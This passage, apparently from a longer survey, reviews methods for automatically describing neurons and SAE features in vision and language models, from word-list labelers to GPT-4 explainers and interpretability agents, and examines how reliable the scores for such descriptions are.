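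Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, included a control of this kind. They rebuilt CLIP's image embeddings from a few entries in a list of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases, taken from captions like those used to train CLIP. When they used 15,000 random directions instead, the rebuilt embeddings were often about as accurate. But the embeddings rebuilt from words were much better for classifying images, so the words captured meaning that the random directions missed.

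Bhalla and colleagues also found that the relevance of the words in the list affects classification. Adding ImageNet's class names to the 15,000 entries significantly improved classification on ImageNet, since a name like "American Staffordshire terrier" doesn't fit into two words. Replacing the list with one written by a language model made classification on CIFAR-100 significantly worse.

All three studies examine predictions or embeddings of whole images, not individual units. A word list can account for a network's predictions and still lack the right word for one of its units. For example, if "cradle", "bus" and "fire escape" together cover the direction for vertical rails, a list without "vertical rails" could pass these tests, but a unit that responds to vertical rails would still get the wrong label.

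## Descriptions written by a model

A labeler that writes its own descriptions needs no word list, so it could label a unit "vertical rails" even if nobody had thought of the phrase beforehand. Its concept vocabulary is whatever the explainer (the model that writes the descriptions) tends to write, which depends on the explainer's training, its prompt, the length limit and the examples it receives. Researchers can't read through this vocabulary in advance, as they could with Broden or a file of 20,000 words, so they can see its limits only in the finished descriptions.

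### A captioner trained on people's descriptions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MILAN, an explainer that learned its vocabulary from people, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). For each of about 20,000 units in seven image networks, they collected the 15 images that activated it most and masked everything except the regions where it fired. Three people per unit then described what the regions had in common.

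The researchers used these 60,000 descriptions to train two models. A captioning model estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe a set of regions *E* with the phrase *d*. A language model estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use the phrase for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the phrase with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

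The second term penalizes stock phrases, much as CLIP-Dissect penalizes words that fit many units. At full strength it also penalizes words like "the" and produces clumsy English, so the researchers set λ to 0.2. They also searched only among 50 phrases to which the captioning model gave a high probability, so the correction can help an unusual phrase only if it is on that shortlist.

MILAN can describe things that have no label in Broden, such as "splashes of water" or "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Hernandez and colleagues tested how far this ability extends beyond the training descriptions by training MILAN on some networks and testing it on others. They measured agreement with human descriptions using BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context.

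| Units whose descriptions MILAN learned from | Units it then described | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| an image generator | other units in the same generator | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| image classifiers | image generators | 0.34 |
| an image classifier | other units in the same classifier | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| image generators | image classifiers | 0.27 |

For the generators, agreement falls by about a third when the training descriptions come from classifiers. This may be because the training set lacks some concepts, which is how the researchers explain MILAN's vague labels. For example, MILAN labeled one generator unit "similar color patterns", while people described it as "sea life". It also gave the label "noodle dishes" to a classifier unit that responded to musical instruments, among other things.

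*CLIP-Dissect* compares two versions of MILAN on a network trained on ImageNet. One version learned from units of both ImageNet and Places365 networks, and the other only from Places365 units. Some of MILAN's labels were very accurate, but many were too general or wrong. On the network's output units, the first version's labels had an average similarity of 0.28 to the correct class names, compared with 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect with a vocabulary of 20,000 common words.

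This test and the original ones reward different vocabularies, so their results can seem to conflict. In the original tests, MILAN agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection did (0.31 to 0.38, against 0.21 to 0.25). Someone who sees 15 pictures of one breed of terrier will probably write "dogs", and so will a captioner trained on such descriptions. The captioner's label then matches what people write but not the class name.

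A better captioning model may not improve the descriptions much. *DeViL* (2023) compares three captioning models trained on the human-written MILAN descriptions, and their average agreement with people was 0.36, 0.38 and 0.38. The shared training text may limit all three, although people's disagreements with one another would also lower the scores. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* describes a later method that uses general-purpose models instead of the human descriptions.

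### Asking GPT-4 what a neuron does

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had already used a general-purpose model for text. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the explaining step as follows:

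1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of the model's training text, each 64 tokens long, through the model. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
2. Record the neuron's activation on every token and choose the five excerpts with the highest single activations.
3. List the tokens of these excerpts one per line, each followed by its activation.
4. Give GPT-4 this list, along with a few worked examples, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.

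The excerpts in step 2 affect which descriptions are possible. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that the most strongly activating excerpts led to better explanations than random ones. The notes also discuss SASC, a similar method tested on artificial text units with known meanings. It recovered 88 percent of the meanings, but only about 67 percent when its creators restricted the texts or added a lot of noise.

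The short length in step 4 also limits the descriptions. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, warns that some neurons may be impossible to describe succinctly because they might represent many concepts at once, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A poor description looks much the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the neuron is polysemantic or the language lacks a term.

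Larger models wrote better descriptions on average, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had a description that scored at least 0.8. A score of 1 would mean that the description predicts the neuron's activations perfectly.

In their list of contributions, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with noticing that the explanations were "overly broad". The examples may encourage broad descriptions. If five excerpts all mention terriers, "dogs" fits them as well as "terriers" does, and only an excerpt about another breed could show that "dogs" is too broad. OpenAI improved the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its description based on the neuron's activations on them.

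In another experiment, described by Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues started from a random direction in a layer, had GPT-4 explain it, shifted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. Some directions are much easier for GPT-4 to describe than neurons are. But the procedure searches for directions that GPT-4 can describe well, so the high scores don't show that the network itself uses them as units.

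### One neuron, several prompts

Lee and colleagues suspected that the long list of tokens and numbers in step 3 was hard to read. They tried four other formats, using the same neurons and worked examples. The most successful one shows each excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron strongly. The differences can be large, as in these examples from Lee and colleagues, with GPT-3.5 as the explainer:

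| Neuron in GPT-2 XL | Description from tokens and numbers | Description from text and a list of active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| layer 36, neuron 818 | financial markets and economic conditions | prepositions, specifically "to" |
| layer 28, neuron 596 | dates or actions in the news industry | the word "been" or words related to time |
| layer 39, neuron 445 | coding or programming, including HTML and cryptocurrency | pronouns and other words that refer back to something |

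On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the descriptions in the middle column between 1.4 and 2.6 and those in the right-hand column between 4.4 and 5.0. In each case, the original format led the explainer to describe the subject of the excerpts, although the neuron responded to particular words or their grammatical role. A separate list makes a repeated "to" easy to notice. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that a preference for topics can occur but not how often.

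Artificial neurons with a known meaning make the errors easier to judge. Bills and colleagues had written 19 of these neuron puzzles, and Lee and colleagues gave them to GPT-4. One neuron fires only on years that are historically wrong. GPT-4 described it correctly in all three attempts with the list of active tokens, but in none with the original format. The published example of a failed attempt mentions only years in historical events. Another neuron fires on words about stopping only when they are negated, and with the original format GPT-4 described it as "verbs related to cessation or stopping". Both wrong descriptions name the right subject but omit the condition that the year is wrong or the word is negated.

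The format matters less when the explainer is stronger. Five of the researchers rated descriptions without knowing which prompt had produced them. With GPT-3.5, the average rating was 3.49 for the original format and 4.31 for the text with a list. With GPT-4, the averages were 4.37 and 4.40, too close to show that either format was better.

The choice of explainer still matters among newer models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini describe the same SAE features while keeping the scorer fixed. The consistency of the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.85, depending on the language model studied and the scoring method. A value of 1 would mean that a feature's score does not depend on the explainer. The descriptions were similar by standard measures of text similarity, so small differences in wording may change what a description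 predicts.

### Training on the best descriptions

An explainer gives different answers even to the same kind of prompt. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used this variation in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately.

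Each prompt contained 10 to 20 excerpts, with the most active tokens marked by brackets, and one worked example. The researchers varied the excerpts and the example, collected many candidate descriptions and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations on other texts. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates had these scores:

| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
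| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| tokens with particular capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| specific delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

Three of the five descriptions are about meanings or subjects and have almost no predictive value. The neuron responds to a spelling pattern, which occurs in English, Russian and Italian excerpts on unrelated subjects. A researcher who made only one attempt could easily have gotten "technical information". This is again a single published example, but it fits the pattern that Lee and colleagues found.

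Variety among the candidates appears to matter. Including more worked examples in the prompt lowered the scores, as did asking the explainer to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suggest that both changes made the candidates more alike.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, which shifted its vocabulary toward phrases that had scored well. The trained model needed 50 attempts to reach the quality that the original model reached with 150.

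But the scorer was also trained on descriptions of this kind, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it could reward patterns that mean little to people. They compared the trained explainer with an expert, who wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could see the scores, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The explainer averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55. A scorer without the special training also gave the explainer a higher score, 0.38 to 0.34, so patterns that only the trained scorer rewards probably don't account for the whole advantage.

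### Asking for one meaning or for several

With each of these prompts, the explainer has to write a single description, which encourages it to find something that the examples share. An explainer prompt from the research group EleutherAI even includes the instruction to write down "general shared features of the text examples". If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, such a prompt makes the explainer more likely to write a vague phrase that covers both or a specific phrase that omits one.

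Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, ask for several meanings instead. Their procedure has four stages:

1. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the texts that activate a neuron most, keeping every plausible clue.
2. Another prompt tells it to "identify all distinct semantic activation conditions" and give each one its own sentence.
3. A clustering program groups sentences with similar meanings and picks one from each group.
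4. GPT-4o rewrites each chosen sentence for up to five rounds, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations.

The neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The prompts were the same for all three models, so they can't fully explain why Llama has about twice as many. They could still inflate all the counts, because the program groups sentences written by GPT-4o rather than the texts that activate the neuron, and two similar sentences are enough to form a group. Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, which may have more meanings than most.

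They compared their results with descriptions produced by Transluce's method for the same Llama neurons:

| Neuron | Single description, shortened | Several descriptions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| layer 5, neuron 12085 | names of certain US cities, often near a university or state name | the token "Rolla"; towns linked to notable institutions or events; any town in the world |
| layer 10, neuron 12241 | words for combinations or sequences, such as "series", "combo" and "succession" | steps in an exact order; "combo" for a pairing of two video-game items; "succession" |

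The three descriptions of neuron 12085 cover roughly one thing at three levels of detail. Rolla is a town in Missouri with a university, so it also fits the second description, and every town fits the third. The single description lists eight places, including Corvallis, Stillwater and Orono. All eight are university towns, but neither method produced that term.

In the description of neuron 12241, "combo" as a pairing of two particular game items is probably a detail from a few excerpts, added when the description was rewritten for a higher score. Although asking for one meaning can hide a second, asking for several can lead the model to split one meaning into three. Running the procedure on artificial neurons built to have one meaning would show how often this happens.

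### Experiments before the description

MAIA (2024), an agent for studying image networks, can check its guesses against new examples, which an explainer that sees only the strongest examples cannot do. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a version of GPT-4 that handles images is given a question about a unit and a set of tools. It can look up the images that activate the unit most, generate new ones from a written prompt, edit them and see how the unit responds. It then chooses the next test.

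Such an agent could test the vertical-rails unit on pictures of radiators or prison bars. On artificial units with known meanings, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people using the same tools. But the agent still has to put each idea into words before the image generator can draw it. It can't test a concept that it doesn't propose or that the generator can't draw.

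*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the idea to text. For each candidate description of an SAE feature, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not. It then measures the feature's activations on these prompts, looks for weaknesses in the description and revises it.

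The usual method described one feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the description became "informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". The first description gave the subject of the texts but not their language. Another feature turned out to respond to Spanish verb forms that express desire, although its first description did not mention Spanish.

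The individual cases are better evidence for the method than the overall win rates. When the original and revised descriptions were ranked on seven measures, a revised one came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was ranked against up to four revisions. With four, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time by chance if all five descriptions were equally good.

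Atkinson and Feucht also relay a more general objection that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. One proposed remedy is to write explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. That would make them precise but also bring back a restricted vocabulary.

### Models that describe their own features

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model describes its own features better than another model does. The explainer model receives a feature's direction instead of example texts. The direction is inserted into the input where a word's embedding would normally go, and the explainer learns to produce the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE features and their descriptions.

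All the features came from Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers tested the explainers on features held out from training. A language model judged how closely each description matched the existing label, and a scorer measured how well the description predicted the feature's activations. The researchers also tested the explainers on Llama's complete activations at one token, which mix many features. All scores are out of 100.

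| Explainer | Match with the existing label | Prediction of feature activations | Prediction for complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matched to the smaller model first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not matched first | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
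| label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

The model beats Qwen by about 6 points at matching labels and by almost 29 points on complete activations, but the earlier version of Llama does just as well as the model itself. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that an explainer's performance depends on how similar its activations are to those of the model it describes.

Results from the 70B model support this explanation. Its activations have a different size, so it needs an added layer to translate them. Training this layer in advance to match the two models' activations raised its score on complete activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen also needed a translation layer, but that layer was not trained in advance, so some of Qwen's gap may come from poor translation.

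Self-explanation also needs less training data. When trained on 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama reached 71 percent of its final score for matching labels, while Qwen reached 35 percent.

The descriptions still depend on an outside vocabulary, because the explainer learns to imitate labels that another procedure wrote. If those labels describe topics more often than grammar, the explainer's descriptions probably will too. Its descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the existing labels, which scored 43.3, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in those labels. Training on many labels may average out random mistakes, but it is unlikely to remove a bias that most of the labels share.

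### What a feature does to the output

Most of these descriptions concern what makes a unit fire, which can leave its role unclear. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The label "periods" would be accurate whether the neuron signals that the next word should start with a capital letter or counts sentences.

A description can instead start from the feature's effect on the output. A language model ends with a matrix, *W*<sub>U</sub>, that converts its final activations into a score for every possible next token. If the vector *d* is the direction that a feature adds to the model's activations, then

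$$\text{token scores} = W_U\, d$$

shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. EleutherAI includes the top tokens in the explainer's prompt along with the activating texts, and considers them useful for sharpening explanations.

An explainer model can label a feature differently depending on whether it is given the texts that activate the feature or the tokens the feature makes more likely. For example, a feature might fire on phrases about bidding and rivalry and make words about warfare more likely. An explainer given only the texts might write "competition", while one given only the tokens might write "war". Both labels could be accurate, but neither alone would show whether it describes the feature's inputs or its effect on the output.

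Starting from the output also means relying on a fixed list again, since the scores cover only the model's own tokens. A feature that makes the tone more formal may have no characteristic next word. The calculation also skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it misses effects that depend on those layers. In either case, the top-scoring tokens may be close to arbitrary, but an explainer will usually find a theme in them anyway.

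## How descriptions are scored

Language models have described hundreds of thousands of units, far more than people could check by hand. Researchers therefore usually use a second language model, the scorer, to check the descriptions. The scorer receives a description and some texts, but not the unit's activations, and predicts where the unit fires. The better its predictions match the real activations, the higher the description's score.

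### Four common scores

Take an invented feature that fires on weekdays and months, and suppose the explainer has described it as "days of the week".

**Simulation** is the scoring method Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL. The scorer predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In "Call me Monday or June", the feature might have an activation of 8 on "Monday" and "June" and 0 on the other words. From the description, the scorer predicts 8 on "Monday" and 0 everywhere else, which gives a correlation of 0.61. Perfect predictions would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0.

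In **detection**, the scorer answers only yes or no for each excerpt. Van der Ben and colleagues show the scorer the 10 excerpts that activate the feature most and 10 random excerpts that don't activate it. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random activating excerpt ranks above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. If the description doesn't cover months and 4 of the 10 activating excerpts mention only months, the scorer accepts the other 6 and rejects everything else, for a score of 0.8.

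**Fuzzing** tests individual tokens. Researchers mark some tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer predicts whether the feature fires on them. It correctly predicts yes for "Monday" and no for "Call", but wrongly predicts no for "June". The score is again an AUC.

**Purity** measures whether a feature activates strongly only for the concept described. The scorer rates how clearly each excerpt expresses the concept, and researchers drop the unclear cases and rank the rest by the feature's real activation. Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the top five excerpts mention Monday, June, Friday, a recipe and a football match, in that order. Only the first and third fit the description. Counting from the top, the share of excerpts that fit is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third. Purity is the average of these two shares, 0.83.

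Detection and fuzzing scores reflect different mistakes. If a feature activates on dates, the description "messages about appointments" could score well on detection, since such messages often contain dates, but badly on fuzzing, because it doesn't indicate which words activate the feature.

### Patterns that neither model can put into words

A unit can get a high score only if the explainer can express its pattern in words and the scorer can apply those words to new texts. If neither model has words for the pattern, the unit scores about as badly as one with no pattern at all.

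Even when a description uses the right words, the scorer may be unable to apply it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to find examples that fit descriptions of neurons. Most of the model's mistakes involved properties such as spelling, because it receives tokens and has no direct access to their letters. The researchers used a program to check those cases. A scorer with this weakness would give a low score to an accurate description of a spelling pattern. The weakness varies between models. Transluce's specially trained scorer, for example, worked well on a description of word fragments.

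Descriptions can also be ambiguous. More than 30 percent of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues point out that "mentions of pizza and related food items" could include pizza ingredients, all Italian food or both. Another description is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. Scorers have to choose one reading, and different scorers might choose differently.

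### High scores for inaccurate descriptions

Few of the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700, or 0.6 percent, while OpenAI's own figure is just over 1,000. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. These numbers are mainly of historical interest now, because they describe one early explainer and one small model.

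Huang and colleagues tested whether the few high scores were deserved by looking for two kinds of error in the descriptions of 300 neurons that scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description, put each one in a sentence and checked whether the neuron fired. To find false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description.

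On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the examples that fit its description (the precision), and the description covered 50 percent of the text that made the neuron fire (the recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions contained information about their neurons, but they were far less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests.

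One neuron had the description "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". It fired on "a singular event for most people" but not on "the most talented artist in the group". It may respond to "most" as a quantity, which would make the "comparison" part of the description wrong, but two sentences aren't enough to tell.

Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the more accurate descriptions. This is partly because all the scores fell in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1.

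An inaccurate description can score so well because of how Bills and colleagues chose their test texts. Each score came from ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the error shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, all five random excerpts will lack it about 99.5 percent of the time, and the description can then get a perfect score.

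### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues developed two general tests for this kind of failure. They start with a unit, its known or best-fitting concept, and a list of the inputs where that concept is present. In the missing labels test, they delete half of the entries at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

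They tried 18 measures on units from image and language models. This table shows how often the score dropped noticeably for some of them:

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| correlation | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| precision | 46% | 100% |
| recall | 99% | 0% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| correlation, with half the inputs chosen for high activation | 88% | 60% |

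A measure passes if its score drops more than 90 percent of the time in both tests, on both real units and simulated ideal ones. Only five pass: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

Recall does not penalize a label for being too broad. For the unit that responds to pets, "animal" has a recall of 1, since every input that activates the unit shows an animal. Much of the human evidence for labels has the same limitation. When raters see only the images that activate a unit most, as they did for CLIP-Dissect, they cannot tell whether a label is too broad, so their approval measures only recall.

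AUC fails for a different reason, which is that most features rarely fire. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description covers those 10 and 10 others. Its F1 is only 0.67 because half the texts it covers are errors. But those 10 errors are a tiny share of the 9,990 texts on which the feature doesn't fire, so its AUC is 0.9995.

The simulation score is a correlation, which passes Oikarinen and colleagues' tests when the inputs are a uniform random sample. It fails with the mixture of top and random excerpts that Bills and colleagues used, and Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low F1 scores in the study of GPT-2 XL neurons to this. They don't test detection or fuzzing by name, but the detection score is an AUC computed on top and random excerpts, so it probably favors broad descriptions as well.

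Generating new inputs from the description has the opposite bias. Concept Induction, for example, confirms a label if at least 80 percent of web pictures matching it activate the neuron. The label "terrier" would pass this test for a neuron that responds to all dogs, because none of the pictures would show another breed. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by also searching ordinary text for activations that the description doesn't cover.

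The choice of measure also matters when the correct answer is known. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every unit-concept pair in networks where they knew each unit's concept, and checked whether correct pairs scored higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation reached 0.88, AUC 0.77 and correlation with top and random inputs 0.66. Many of these units were output units, which tend to match their concepts closely, so results for hidden units could differ.

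### Turning a description back into a set

A more demanding test is to apply a description to every input it could cover and compare the result with what the unit does. This is practical when the inputs are single tokens, because a model's whole list of tokens is short enough to check. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* with 168,964 tokens and 36 SAEs of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

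Claude Haiku 5.5 was given 30 tokens that activated a feature and 30 that didn't, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate step, the model was given only the rule and picked out the tokens that satisfied it. One rule, for a feature that responds to tokens starting with "b", scored 0.93 on tokens set aside for testing, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The feature also fires on tokens like "getBean" and "listBox", where the "b" comes later.

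The test tokens had hidden the problem because they included a fixed number from each group instead of reflecting the groups' true proportions, so a broad rule had few chances to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say such features respond roughly to "the letter near the start". They compared the model's rules with four simple ones, such as "starts with the letter" and "contains the letter", and every rule had an F1 between 0.55 and 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. English may have no short phrase that describes exactly which tokens the feature responds to.

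They also used descriptions to search for features, starting from the tokens on which two features fire together. They studied 120 such overlaps and, for 37 of them, found a rule that scored above 0.7. For each of these rules, they collected all the tokens it accepts and looked for the smallest feature that fires on at least 70 percent of them.

The rules covered far more than the sets they came from. On average, an overlap contained only 41 percent of the tokens that its rule accepted. The search usually ended at a third feature that was even larger, and on average only 19 percent of that feature's tokens satisfied the rule. For example, one overlap had been described as farming terms, but the search led to a feature for everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns.

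Part of this comes from the search, which accepts only features that cover most of the rule's tokens and so favors large ones. The SAE may also have no single feature for farming. Descriptions of individual features did better, with 46 percent of the rules leading back to the feature they described. These experiments use isolated tokens, so they can't show how well descriptions work for features that depend on context.

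### How stable the scores are

Scores also change with details of the procedure that have nothing to do with the unit. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for SAE features of two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and kept Gemini Flash as the scorer. They then varied one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus, or collection of texts (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub);
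- the random draw, with five different sets of 10 excerpts from the 100 that activated a feature most;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description.

To summarize the results, they use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within features}}$$

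If scores differ between features but each feature gets the same score every time, the ICC is 1. If the variance is 0.03 between features and 0.01 within them, the ICC is 0.75. The researchers count 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features.

| What varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
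|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| random draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| random draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

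Changing the explainer affects the scores, but for simulation, detection and purity, changing the corpus or the draw disrupts them much more. Fuzzing is unreliable in every row. In a separate estimate, the explainer accounted for 5 to 11 percent of the variation. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50 percent and the corpus for 38 percent according to the appendix, but the main text gives 59 percent for the draw.

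Scores may disagree between corpora because a feature really behaves differently in, say, computer code and encyclopedia articles, which wouldn't be a fault in the score. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, since scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general web text. Nor can it explain disagreement between random samples from the same corpus.

Simulation scores can differ even when the description is the same. One Pythia feature received the same published description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of the five draws. The scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, and only the test excerpts can account for the difference.

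The average simulation score on Pythia also moved from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict, so a researcher who picks the best-scoring features for closer study would pick a different set after a new draw. Part of the noise may come from how the researchers ran simulation, since their published prompt calls for one number per excerpt instead of one per token, which leaves few numbers to correlate.

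The low values for detection and fuzzing are probably also due to how poorly these tests distinguished between features. With ten activating excerpts, one wrong answer changes the detection score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of scores across features in each draw. A typical difference between features therefore amounted to about one answer. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, so this version of the test could hardly distinguish features.

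Stable scores can be misleading too. One Apertus feature received four unrelated descriptions, one from each corpus:

| Corpus | Description, shortened | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| the Pile | headings, titles or introductory sections | 0.68 |
| C4 | physical properties or characteristics of objects | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | attribution of statements or beliefs | 0.82 |
| GitHub code | assembly language code | 0.82 |

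Each description predicts the feature fairly well in its own corpus, so readers can't tell from the scores that the other three exist. This resembles the BERT illusion, except that here every description also has a score that seems to confirm it.

The researchers also limited descriptions to ten words instead of the usual one or two sentences, because GPT-4o-mini tended to write more than Gemini Flash. The limit made little difference to average scores on Pythia, but it lowered simulation scores for both explainers on Apertus. According to the appendix text, detection also dropped on Apertus, though the figure caption describes that effect as minimal. These results suggest that the effect of a length limit depends on the model under study.

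The study compared only two explainers, both small commercial models of similar ability, so a weaker or much stronger explainer could matter more. It also used only one scorer and one layer of each model. The high values for paraphrases may be somewhat inflated because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while the ICCs for simulation and detection stayed at about 0.8 or higher.

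The study measures whether scores are repeatable, not whether they are valid. A score that always favored broad descriptions could be perfectly repeatable. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several random draws before comparing SAEs, because the SAE's design accounted for at most 3 percent of the variation in all but one case.

### Good scores for untrained networks

If scores reflect what a network has learned, they should fall sharply when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on the same models with random weights. They used a Llama model to describe and score 100 features from each SAE, scoring mainly by fuzzing.

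In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. Detection gave similar results. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smaller models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word never had the same input twice. Features from this control scored close to chance, which shows that the test can give low scores to features with no pattern.

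Features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, whereas features in the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe because the word itself can be the label. A high average score may therefore show only that the features are easy to describe.

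Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the high scores. The text may already have a structure in which many features share the same space and only a few are present at once, and a random network may largely preserve it. Or the random network may strengthen or even create this structure. They use small artificial examples to show that both explanations are plausible, but don't decide between them. In either case, an SAE could find features that are real patterns in the text but did not come from training the network.

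### Whether the description identifies neurons the network uses

All these scores compare a description with activations, so they can't show whether the network uses the unit for the concept described. Huang and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one input to another. GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024" and "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If certain neurons carry the year, copying their activations from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "2001".

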